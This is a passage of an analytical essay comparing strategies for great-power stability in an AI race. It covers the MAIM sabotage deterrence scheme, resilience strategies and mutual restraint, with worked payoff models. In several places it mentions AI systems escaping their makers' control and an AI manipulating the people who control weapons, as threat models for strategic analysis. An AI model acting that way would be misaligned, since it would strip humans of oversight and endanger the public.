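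Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), say that security must be strong enough to stop other groups from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Companies cannot easily keep criminals and terrorists out while leaving their projects open to foreign intelligence services. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), observers in 2025 generally placed AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out the most capable states. The security MIRI describes presumably lies somewhere between those levels and the highest, but nobody has shown that such a middle range exists.

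*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by contrast, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. This would make sense for a country that wanted to protect its projects, but it would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### A reversal of Cold War practice

MAIM relies on AI projects being vulnerable to attack, whereas Cold War stability rested on forces that could survive one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of MAD: the superpowers were safe because neither could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy.

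The contrast is weaker if we compare data centres with cities instead of missiles. The ABM Treaty deliberately left cities open to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues draw on that precedent. A state whose AI project had been wrecked might also still be able to wreck the attacker's. The state that struck first would then soon lose its own project too, and would gain little.

But disabling a rival's data centre gives a state more time in the race, whereas destroying a city in the Cold War did not bring a superpower closer to winning anything. If AI also becomes a state's best tool for both cyberattack and cyber defence, whoever disables the other's AI first may escape retaliation. MAIM would then create the kind of first-strike advantage that Cold War strategists tried to remove, and would probably do so late in the takeoff, when the stakes are highest.

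MAIM depends on sabotage staying cheaper than protection, because only then does a build-up look pointless. Jervis, however, thought cheap attack made arms races worse. The competition might simply shift to finding new means of sabotage and new defences against them.

Tan gives a reason for the threat to come before the race ends. In a nuclear standoff, the gain that would justify a first strike is

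[I + (1 − π) × D] / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from a failed strike, and I is the cost of trying. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for a gain of about 12, but one with a 10 percent chance needs a gain of 910. Secure forces protect a state by keeping π low. In Tan's race to AGI, the loser has no credible second strike. A penalty that can only come after the finish is therefore worthless, and MAIM would impose it earlier.

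Sabotage under MAIM is preventive, like the American action against Iran's nuclear programme to which Hendrycks and Khoja compare it, although they call it "preemption". The distinction affects how we judge the scheme, because a preventive motive does not go away when a crisis ends.

### No clear line to cross

In an early critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object, among other things, that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr repeats this objection, and Wildeford and Delaney call it the "salami slicing problem". If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, no single step gives China a clear reason to act.

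Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a line. Disruption is warranted, they say, if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They add that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

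The power grid is a weak example because a national blackout is unmistakable, and only Washington's response is in doubt. With AI research, it may be unclear whether the event has happened at all. A government can stay well clear of a vague line if it knows which actions would bring it closer, but a company whose AI systems do a little more of its research each month may never see a moment when it should have stopped.

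Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described that sort of gradual change, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs the whole cycle. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 with researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviewees were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, but it included people who build these systems.

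A line drawn at a recursion might also come too late. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis thinks the step from acceptable use to a decisive advantage could be very short. Abecassis also worries that developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this with less information than the developers have.

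The proposed remedy is to set the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could observe these more easily, but the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, and say that the transparency they propose could support earlier lines. But limiting chips and data centres amounts to an enforced halt, and rivals would have to treat ordinary commercial growth as a threat.

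### Whether sabotage could stop a determined state

The RAND critics doubt that the United States or China could carry out the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move its work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Abecassis notes that developers who detect interference can restore an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached.

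Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is vulnerable now, and that protecting it would take a long time. The two sides partly have different targets in mind, since disabling hundreds of sites would be very hard, but stopping a recursion that needed a handful of the largest data centres would not be. Barnett and Scher say that the feasibility of sabotage depends on the technology. States could fairly easily disrupt large training runs, but they might get no warning if a major advance needed only a small amount of extra training on an existing model.

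Even if sabotage usually worked, the threat of it might not deter a state from pursuing its project. As Rehman and colleagues point out, a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose rival stops it, so it may as well try. In the example above, the threat works only because a failed attempt leaves the state worse off than not trying. Otherwise, only certain failure would deter it.

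The stakes make this worse. If the prize for leading were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the expected gain from speeding up would be 100, and the condition would become

(1 − q) × (100 − 4) > 3.

Sabotage would then have to succeed about 97 percent of the time to deter a state from speeding up. If the rival were certain to attempt sabotage but succeeded only half the time, the state that sped up would still have an expected gain of 45. To deter it, the rival would have to inflict at least that much damage by other means.

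This is roughly the argument of *Refining MAIM*, which separates denial (making the project fail) from punishment (making the state regret trying). Deterrence by denial is usually more stable. But if sabotage only delays a project, a state that thinks it is competing for dominance or survival may accept the delay, and the saboteur would have to threaten something broader. MAIM's escalation ladder ends with such threats. Mazarr suspects that a fast enough state might finish its project before anyone could attack it, and then be able to prevent the attack.

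Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection that could have gone to research, and it may choose less dangerous methods if rivals specifically threaten to sabotage recursion. Slowing the project and changing its course is a much lower standard for success than deterring it.

Sabotage that only slows a project may still be useful. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises on AI rivalry in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects kept advancing, but more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. Even physical attacks did not halt development in any of these exercises. Delay can also reduce the temptation to start a war. In the earlier bargaining model, the lagging state attacked when its position collapsed over four periods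 but not when the same decline took six. Covert sabotage that slowed the decline could therefore help prevent an open attack, provided that the victim did not treat the sabotage as an act of war.

### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues thought the worst feature of MAIM was that it would produce crises in which each side watched the other's AI work with near-paranoia, unsure when the critical moment had come. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

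Suppose a state regularly reviews its intelligence on a rival, and in 5 percent of reviews the rival has begun a recursion. The reviewers recognize 90 percent of real cases but also raise false alarms in 10 percent of the other reviews. Correct alarms then occur in 4.5 percent of all reviews and false alarms in 9.5 percent, so about two in three alarms are false. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that had not begun a recursion.

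Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early attacks. They fear that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, AI projects are more dangerous when nobody can sabotage them.

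The reply is right about the motive but less convincing about the means, because MAIM asks states to stay vulnerable, prepare to exploit each other's vulnerability, and make sure everyone knows it. A government that did none of this would have the same fear but fewer ways to act on it in haste. The escalation ladder is the best answer to false alarms, since covert interference with the wrong project does far less harm than a missile strike. But this answer depends on covert sabotage continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became able to resist it, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

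### Differences from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI lacks most of them or may lack them. The table pairs each feature with Hendrycks and Khoja's answer, whether stated in their essay or implied by it.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is a clear line | Progress comes in small steps | Recursion is a line, and ambiguity can deter |
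| States can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to assess | Spies already watch, and inspections could follow |
| The attacker is known | AI attacks may be hard to trace | Sabotage can deter even if nobody traces it |
| Retaliatory forces survive | Unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail | Today's projects are exposed and slow to protect |
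| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way yet | Norms will change as officials see the stakes |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful, because under MAIM a state disrupts a project when it sees a threat and does not wait for an attack. That makes the question about surviving forces irrelevant, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work, which matters even more when sabotage is the only threat.

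Their answer on tracing sabotage conflicts with their claim that, if other communication fails, they expect early acts of sabotage to tell the rival that it has crossed a line. If a project fails mysteriously, its managers learn nothing about anyone's red lines and may blame a bug or the wrong country. It would be difficult for sabotage on the lower steps of the ladder to be both deniable and a clear warning.

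In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defended MAIM conceded that it is less stable than MAD because visibility is limited and sabotage might not work. The reader thought neither problem was serious at the time, when security was terrible and there were few leading data centres, but expected that states would eventually have to deal with both.

### Visibility, sabotage and breakout time

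According to Barnett and Scher, the stability of such a standoff depends on three main factors. States must be able to see each other's AI progress and to sabotage it, and breakout time must be long enough for them to do both. Breakout time is the time between a detectable step toward a dangerous AI capability and having that capability.

Suppose a state takes three months to recognize a recursion and one month to decide what to do, then tries three steps on the ladder for two months each. It needs ten months. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the state has time to start with mild measures. If the recursion takes six months, only two months remain after the decision, and the state has to choose between one mild attempt and something much more violent. If it takes three weeks, the state finds out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months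 to years, so much of the dispute is about where in that range the time falls.

By the same arithmetic, short breakout times endanger peace before anyone breaks out. A state that knows it will have no time to respond once a recursion begins must either act earlier, on weaker evidence, or not act at all.

All three factors can change. States could improve visibility by agreeing to let each other monitor their projects, much as the Open Skies treaty allowed reconnaissance flights. They could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But if AI could already automate AI research, a state might break out quickly even with little computing power, and governments might have to delete the AI systems too. Barnett and Scher think deletion would be difficult to verify.

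Sabotage may become harder with repeated use, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair. Barnett and Scher ask whether the available methods might eventually run out. A standoff that depends on repeated sabotage could therefore be stable for a few years and then fail.

Visibility is the most doubtful of the three at present. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the scheme's proponents underestimate how hard reliable observation is. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Abecassis considers the proposal for inspections circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency but needs transparency to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage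 may solve this problem, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, if it reveals enough to make the first threats believable.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

The prediction that MAIM will emerge rests on three assumptions, according to an IAPS essay that takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China then sabotages American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The essay puts the chances of these at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, so the chance of all three is about 25 percent.

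The main argument against the first assumption is that a nuclear arsenal may be hard to neutralize even with superintelligence. China might hold back from sabotage because it feared retaliation or believed it could catch up by copying American models. The United States might refuse to back down if it could continue developing AI in protected or scattered facilities, or if hawks in Washington saw compromise as weakness.

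On these estimates, the other 75 percent includes a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not give way. For every three cases in which the scheme restrains the leader, there are two in which sabotage leads to a confrontation. These are one analyst's rough guesses, but they show that a government could consider MAIM a plausible forecast but a poor policy.

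The essay adds that a successful start would not guarantee a lasting standoff, because either side might still attempt a secret breakout, and that the outcome would probably depend largely on verification. China would also probably have to limit its own AI development, because Washington would have little reason to accept the arrangement if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

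### Which takeoffs suit MAIM

In a slow and level takeoff, MAIM is of little use because neither side has much reason to attack. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, and therefore prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of sabotage. Mueller, too, has since turned to making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

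MAIM has a larger role in a slow takeoff with a widening gap, but the laggard has no clear moment to act. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that no single advance may bring a decisive advantage, which might instead require a state to be many levels ahead of its rival. Salami slicing, in which the leader advances in steps too small to provoke sabotage, would therefore be a serious problem. The laggard has time to use mild measures, and even modest delays could keep the gap from growing too large. But it may have to repeat them for years while the leader improves its defences, so it might do better to steal the leader's models.

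MAIM fits best when one state is clearly ahead and a sharp acceleration in AI progress takes about a year or more. The trailing state then has a strong reason to act, a fairly distinct event to watch for, and time to start with the mildest steps on the escalation ladder. If the acceleration takes only weeks, MAIM fails as a response and instead encourages an early attack.

It is harder to judge whether deterrence would work between near-equal rivals approaching a sudden jump in capability. Each could threaten the other's project and use that threat to press for a joint slowdown. But both are moving fast, and they may not know who is ahead. Progress also accelerates towards the end, so the threat would have to take effect earlier, while breakout time is still longer than the time needed to notice and respond.

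Deterrence by threatened sabotage works only while dangerous AI needs large, concentrated and visible data centres. If new methods let a state do the same work with a few chips, or spread it across many ordinary buildings, rivals would no longer have warning of the work or a clear target to sabotage.

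## The case for resilience on a gradual path

MAIM is meant to keep the peace by leaving AI projects open to attack. Some strategists at RAND would prefer to make such attacks pointless. They argue that a state has little reason to attack a rival that can absorb the damage and carry on, especially if AI power arrives in many uneven steps and no single step brings dominance. In February 2026 Mazarr proposed a strategy of this kind, called Resilient Equilibrium.

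### Why there may be no moment to strike

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. Greater intelligence may bring quick results in software but slower ones in biology or strategic decision-making, where outcomes depend on chance and many interacting causes. Even a breakthrough takes time to change the balance of power, because scientists have to validate it and factories have to make the product. Mazarr also thinks superintelligence will probably require a variety of new training methods, which will make progress more uneven.

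In the earlier bargaining model, a lagging state attacks only if it expects to lose a lot of power in the next period. Mazarr in effect claims that the expected loss will be small in every period. On this view, the gradual progress that leaves MAIM without a clear line to enforce also keeps lagging states from attacking.

But the laggard that never attacked in that model still ended up with a twentieth of the stake. Small steps can add up to dominance if they all favour the same state, so the argument also depends on rivals being able to catch up. A RAND study describes two views. On one, rivals invest and imitate, so early advantages erode, and only the speed is uncertain. On the other, AGI could let a leader entrench its position for good. Mazarr's strategy depends on something like the first view, which would be less plausible if better AI sped up research and made the lead compound.

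In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon gives a separate reason to doubt that any one step would bring dominance. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, a rival would need either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also add decoys or move its missile submarines into large lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs.

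Rapid economic growth would not be enough either. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by much richer countries. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons, and suggests no remedy for it.

Other countries' defences would also improve during a takeoff. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticizes a rapid-takeoff scenario for giving the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they were. He accepts that this objection is stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

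Gradual progress will calm governments only if they believe it is gradual. Mazarr reports that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts do not expect China to be at a severe disadvantage soon and consider the wide use of AI as important as having the best model. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Their beliefs about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability.

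### The four elements of Resilient Equilibrium

The strategy begins with restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would each formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress. Mazarr calls this a commitment not to pre-empt, though it would mainly rule out preventive attacks. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries would not expect to be subjugated. The two governments could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

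Mazarr admits that the two countries distrust each other too much for promises to solve the problem, and sees the pledge as a base for further measures. The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of the pledge's value. Suppose an attacker would lose an extra 0.5 by breaking it, perhaps in trade and allies. When the laggard's chance of winning falls suddenly from 0.4 to 0.1, the pledge lowers the result of the attack test only from 3.05 to 3.00, and the laggard still attacks because any result above 1 means war. When the same fall takes four steps, the pledge lowers the first result from 1.025 to 0.975, and the peace holds. The effect is small because the pledge also penalizes later attacks, which makes waiting worse for the laggard.

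The pledge would also stop a state from forcibly shutting down a rival's project that was getting out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the danger of losing control a good reason for sabotage. Mazarr would address it through better warning, work on controlling AI, and a society that can withstand accidents.

Intelligence is the next element. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and to be able to spot accidents and trace attacks. In another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of its key needs was to work out who was responsible. A government that mistook such an attack for a Chinese one might start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

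The strategy also calls for investing enough in developing and using AI to avoid falling decisively behind. A government that expects to keep up has less reason to do something desperate.

Mazarr's proposal centres on resilience. It would protect the AI sector by hiding, dispersing and hardening its facilities, defending them actively, and keeping spare capacity. Society would also need stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure, public training, and practice in working while important systems are down. Mazarr includes these wider measures because the main danger may be a series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power supply. Few of these harms would come from another great power, and bombing that power's data centres would not prevent the rest.

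Little of this resilience exists yet. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience over sweeping restrictions but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

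### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to AI in a strategy they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI sector harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve. The strategy's priorities are to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

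Resilient Equilibrium depends on a forecast that AI will progress gradually, whereas Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to work however AI develops. This makes the military countermeasures more important. If AI helped a rival find submarines, for example, a state could respond with quieter submarines or better decoys, which would protect its ability to retaliate and so improve crisis stability. A missile shield would also counter a rival's forces, but it could revive the Cold War worry that a shield works best for the side that strikes first.

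A country that does not try to win the race to AGI needs a reason to think second place is tolerable. Jackson offers one by comparing the race to a sprint followed by a marathon. In this view, the country that reaches AGI first gains benefits that build up over years rather than arriving all at once, minus the damage from whatever goes wrong. Jackson expects many accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems.

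Suppose advanced AI brings a country gross benefits of 100 a year. The leader loses 50 of that to accidents and misuse. A better-prepared follower starts two years later but loses only 20. After five years the leader has gained 250 and the follower 240, and after six years the follower is ahead by 320 to 300. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to race. But a government worried about a decisive advantage would fear that the leader would use its two years to shut the follower out, and the example assumes that this does not happen.

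### How protection lowers the gain from attacking

Missile submarines helped keep the Cold War peace because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all. Protected data centres could have a similar effect. Suppose an attacker can strike five sites, with a 0.9 chance of destroying each. The attacker would gain 50 from destroying all of its rival's computing capacity, and a proportional amount from destroying part of it. It would lose 10 by attacking, including losses from the likely retaliation. Hardening a site cuts the chance of destroying it to 0.5.

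| Rival's data centres | Capacity lost, on average | Worth to the attacker | Does a cost of 10 deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal sites | 90% | 45 | No |
| 20 equal sites | 22.5% | 11.25 | Not quite |
| 20 equal, hardened sites | 12.5% | 6.25 | Yes |
| 20 hardened sites with the same exploitable software flaw | Up to 100% | Up to 50 | Probably not |

Spare chips and stored copies of the models would reduce the attacker's gain further, because the victim could recover sooner.

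The shared flaw in the last row is a realistic worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that a few companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it (ARI, 2026). The group wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Housing identical systems in more buildings protects them from missiles but does little against a cyberattack that works on all of them.

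The comparison with submarines also has a limit. Nuclear deterrence needs only a minimum force to survive, and one submarine could destroy enough cities to deter an attack. A state's position in an AI race depends on how much capacity each side has left, so one surviving data centre could not keep it level. AI projects therefore need more thorough protection than missiles did to make an attack equally pointless.

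Mazarr partly avoids this problem by requiring more than the survival of data centres. The victim should keep enough means of retaliation, of many kinds, that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The United States and China already have nuclear forces that would survive a raid on data centres. But neither is likely to start a nuclear war over a ruined training run, so the threat of retaliation is weakest against covert sabotage. Defence against sabotage would have to rely mostly on physical protection and cybersecurity.

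### Whether protection encourages building

A state may build faster if it no longer fears sabotage. In the earlier example, the state held back once sabotage was more likely than not to stop its effort. If protection cuts that chance to 20 percent, the expected gain after allowing for shared risk is 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8. This exceeds the cost of 3, so the state speeds up. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, takes the opposite approach to protection and has countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

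Protection from sabotage encourages building much less on the path that Mazarr expects. In the slow and level takeoff, speeding up was not worthwhile even without the threat of sabotage, so protection would not start a race there. Protection encourages building most when leading brings a large advantage, which is also when a rival has the most to fear.

Submarines were easier for a rival to accept because hiding a missile at sea did not bring its owner closer to disarming anyone. A protected data centre contains the build-up that the rival fears. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review of the Rideout strategy on an anonymous blog, objects that Beijing might see hardening as preparation for a breakout. Concealment would make this worse. Mazarr recommends both hiding parts of the AI sector and learning as much as possible about the rival's. If both governments followed this advice,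 each would hide what the other most wanted to see. Hardening sites at known locations seems safer than hiding them, even if it protects them less.

The advice to keep level with a rival can also sustain an arms race. Suppose each government fears that its rival has a fifth more computing power than it can detect, and builds enough to match. Each then sees the other's increase and builds more in response, so the total grows without limit even though neither wants to lead.

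The outcome depends on how far behind its rival a government is willing to be. Mazarr sometimes speaks of avoiding a decisive disadvantage and sometimes of staying even. A government with the first goal can ignore a small lead by its rival, which is reasonable if progress is gradual and followers catch up. A government that insists on staying even will keep building if it can't see its rival's progress clearly.

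### What remains if progress jumps

Mazarr concedes that all this could change if "a single, profound threshold" forced one side to confront the possibility of defeat. The strategy is meant to have "shock absorbers" for such moments, but some of them look weak. In the bargaining model, the pledge barely changed the result when the shift was sudden. Investment meant to keep the rivals level turns into a race when they are nearly equal and approaching a jump. Better intelligence could even provoke an attack, because near-equal rivals in the bargaining model had little reason to fight until one learned that it was behind.

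Protecting the leader's projects would still help. If it reduced the laggard's present chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.15, the laggard would not attack even if it expected that chance to fall to 0.1 next period. The test result would be 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55, well below the threshold of 1. But peace would hold because an attack would probably fail, and the laggard would still have strong reason to look for another way to stop the leader.

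The protection would have to be in place already, because a leader that suddenly hardens its projects sharply shifts power away from the laggard. If the hardening alone is about to cut the laggard's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.15, the test result is 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.6, and the laggard attacks before the work is finished. If the same protection takes effect over five equal steps, the result never rises above 0.8.

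Protecting nuclear forces on both sides would do more to reduce the fear that could lead a state to attack. A laggard that is confident its missiles would survive has less to lose when its rival pulls ahead, so a leader that wants to avoid war has some interest in the laggard's security. Fearon thinks states could restore a threatened second-strike capability, but warns that some ways of doing so would be dangerous. For example, states might hide nuclear weapons in an adversary's country, or use missiles that accept no instructions after launch.

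Nuclear states might also lack the time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that Cold War deterrence survived partly because each advance in missiles came slowly and made little difference by itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that major American weapons, including the new Columbia-class missile submarines, are planned to serve until late this century. If AI made research on detecting submarines five times faster, ten years would bring fifty years of progress at the old pace, and much of the fleet that has to stay hidden would still be new.

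## The case for mutual restraint or an agreed halt

MAIM and resilience both let the AI build-up continue. A third group of writers thinks the build-up is the main danger, because it produces sudden shifts in power that tempt the side that is behind to attack, and because it leaves little time to make the AI safe. They want the United States and China either to slow down together or to agree not to build superintelligence.

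### How the argument for racing turns against itself

*The Manhattan Trap* takes its name from calls for an American crash programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. Such calls assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

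Racing to build superintelligence also raises the risk of war, as described earlier. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no one to race against. Washington might keep its progress secret, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. Or China might be too confident of winning to see a need to attack, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. If China can steal the research, racing doesn't produce a lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to use force.

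The same assumptions also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its makers too if it escaped their control. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, because rivals could notice a slowly growing lead and copy the advances or interfere. But fast progress leaves less time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones.

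The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is to democracy. If superintelligence gives a state overwhelming power over other states, it gives whoever controls the system similar power over everyone else in the country. That might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and any of them could then stage a coup much more easily. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could therefore end liberal democracy, especially if the race had forced the government to work quickly and in secret. This is their reply to advocates of racing, who often say that a Chinese victory would be a victory for authoritarianism.

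This is a strong reply to anyone certain that superintelligence will bring dominance, but a weaker one to a government that thinks dominance unlikely and wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman don't object to pursuing a general technological lead, and they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That expectation seems doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by gradually automating the research behind their commercial models.

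Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. They also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that America should race because it could later give up part of its lead to work on safety. This plan depends on China not launching a preventive war, on Washington then being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and on American leaders choosing to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

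### Whether arms races lead to wars

Historical evidence gives some support to the fear that arms races end in war, but researchers have disagreed sharply about how much. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war (82 percent), compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

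Critics objected that Wallace counted each pair of opposing states separately, so the two world wars supplied many of the cases. In 1983, Paul Diehl repeated the count with a different measure of arms races and without splitting up the large wars. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in the data had no mutual build-up before them.

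Even a strong correlation would leave the cause unclear. Governments arm when they expect a war, and a quarrel over territory can produce both the weapons and the fighting. Studies that start from disputes also leave out any rivalry in which weapons deterred a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this last problem in a 2005 article, cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, by looking for arms races within long-running rivalries, whether or not a dispute had begun. They still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely.

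Most of these cases involved conventional weapons, while the largest nuclear arms race ended without a war between the superpowers. The studies also do not isolate cases in which a state attacked because it was about to lose the race, which matter most for AI. The record suggests that states in an arms race have a dangerous relationship, but it does not show how much safer they would be if they stopped racing.

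### Two versions of the dilemma

The danger of a race gives states a reason to avoid it, but whether they can depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint as long as the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race.

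*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that changing a single number can turn one game into the other. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets a large prize and the other a smaller one. If either accelerates, both bear a shared penalty representing the added risk of catastrophe.

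Suppose the state that comes first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both make the same choice, each has an equal chance of coming first, but a state that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance. In each cell below, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's. The shared cost in the first table is 10.

| Shared cost of 10 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
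| **State restrains** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **State races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings the state 66 instead of 60 if its rival shows restraint, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 50 each, though both could have had 60. The next case raises the shared cost to 25 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Shared cost of 25 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
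|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **State races** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

This is a trust dilemma. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets a payoff of 60 by doing the same and only 51 by racing. But if the rival races, the state does better by racing too, because the rival's racing has already imposed the shared loss on both.

The situation becomes a trust dilemma when the shared loss exceeds 16, which is what a state gains by accelerating alone before subtracting that loss. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 16 divided by the shared loss. That threshold is 64 percent for a loss of 25 and 10 percent for a loss of 160.

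Katzke and Futerman believe that AI presents an easier kind of trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification of a halt could work even if it were far from perfect.

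In another, less encouraging example of theirs, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned with survival would go ahead. Stopping would be rational only if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 percent.

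### Who cuts corners

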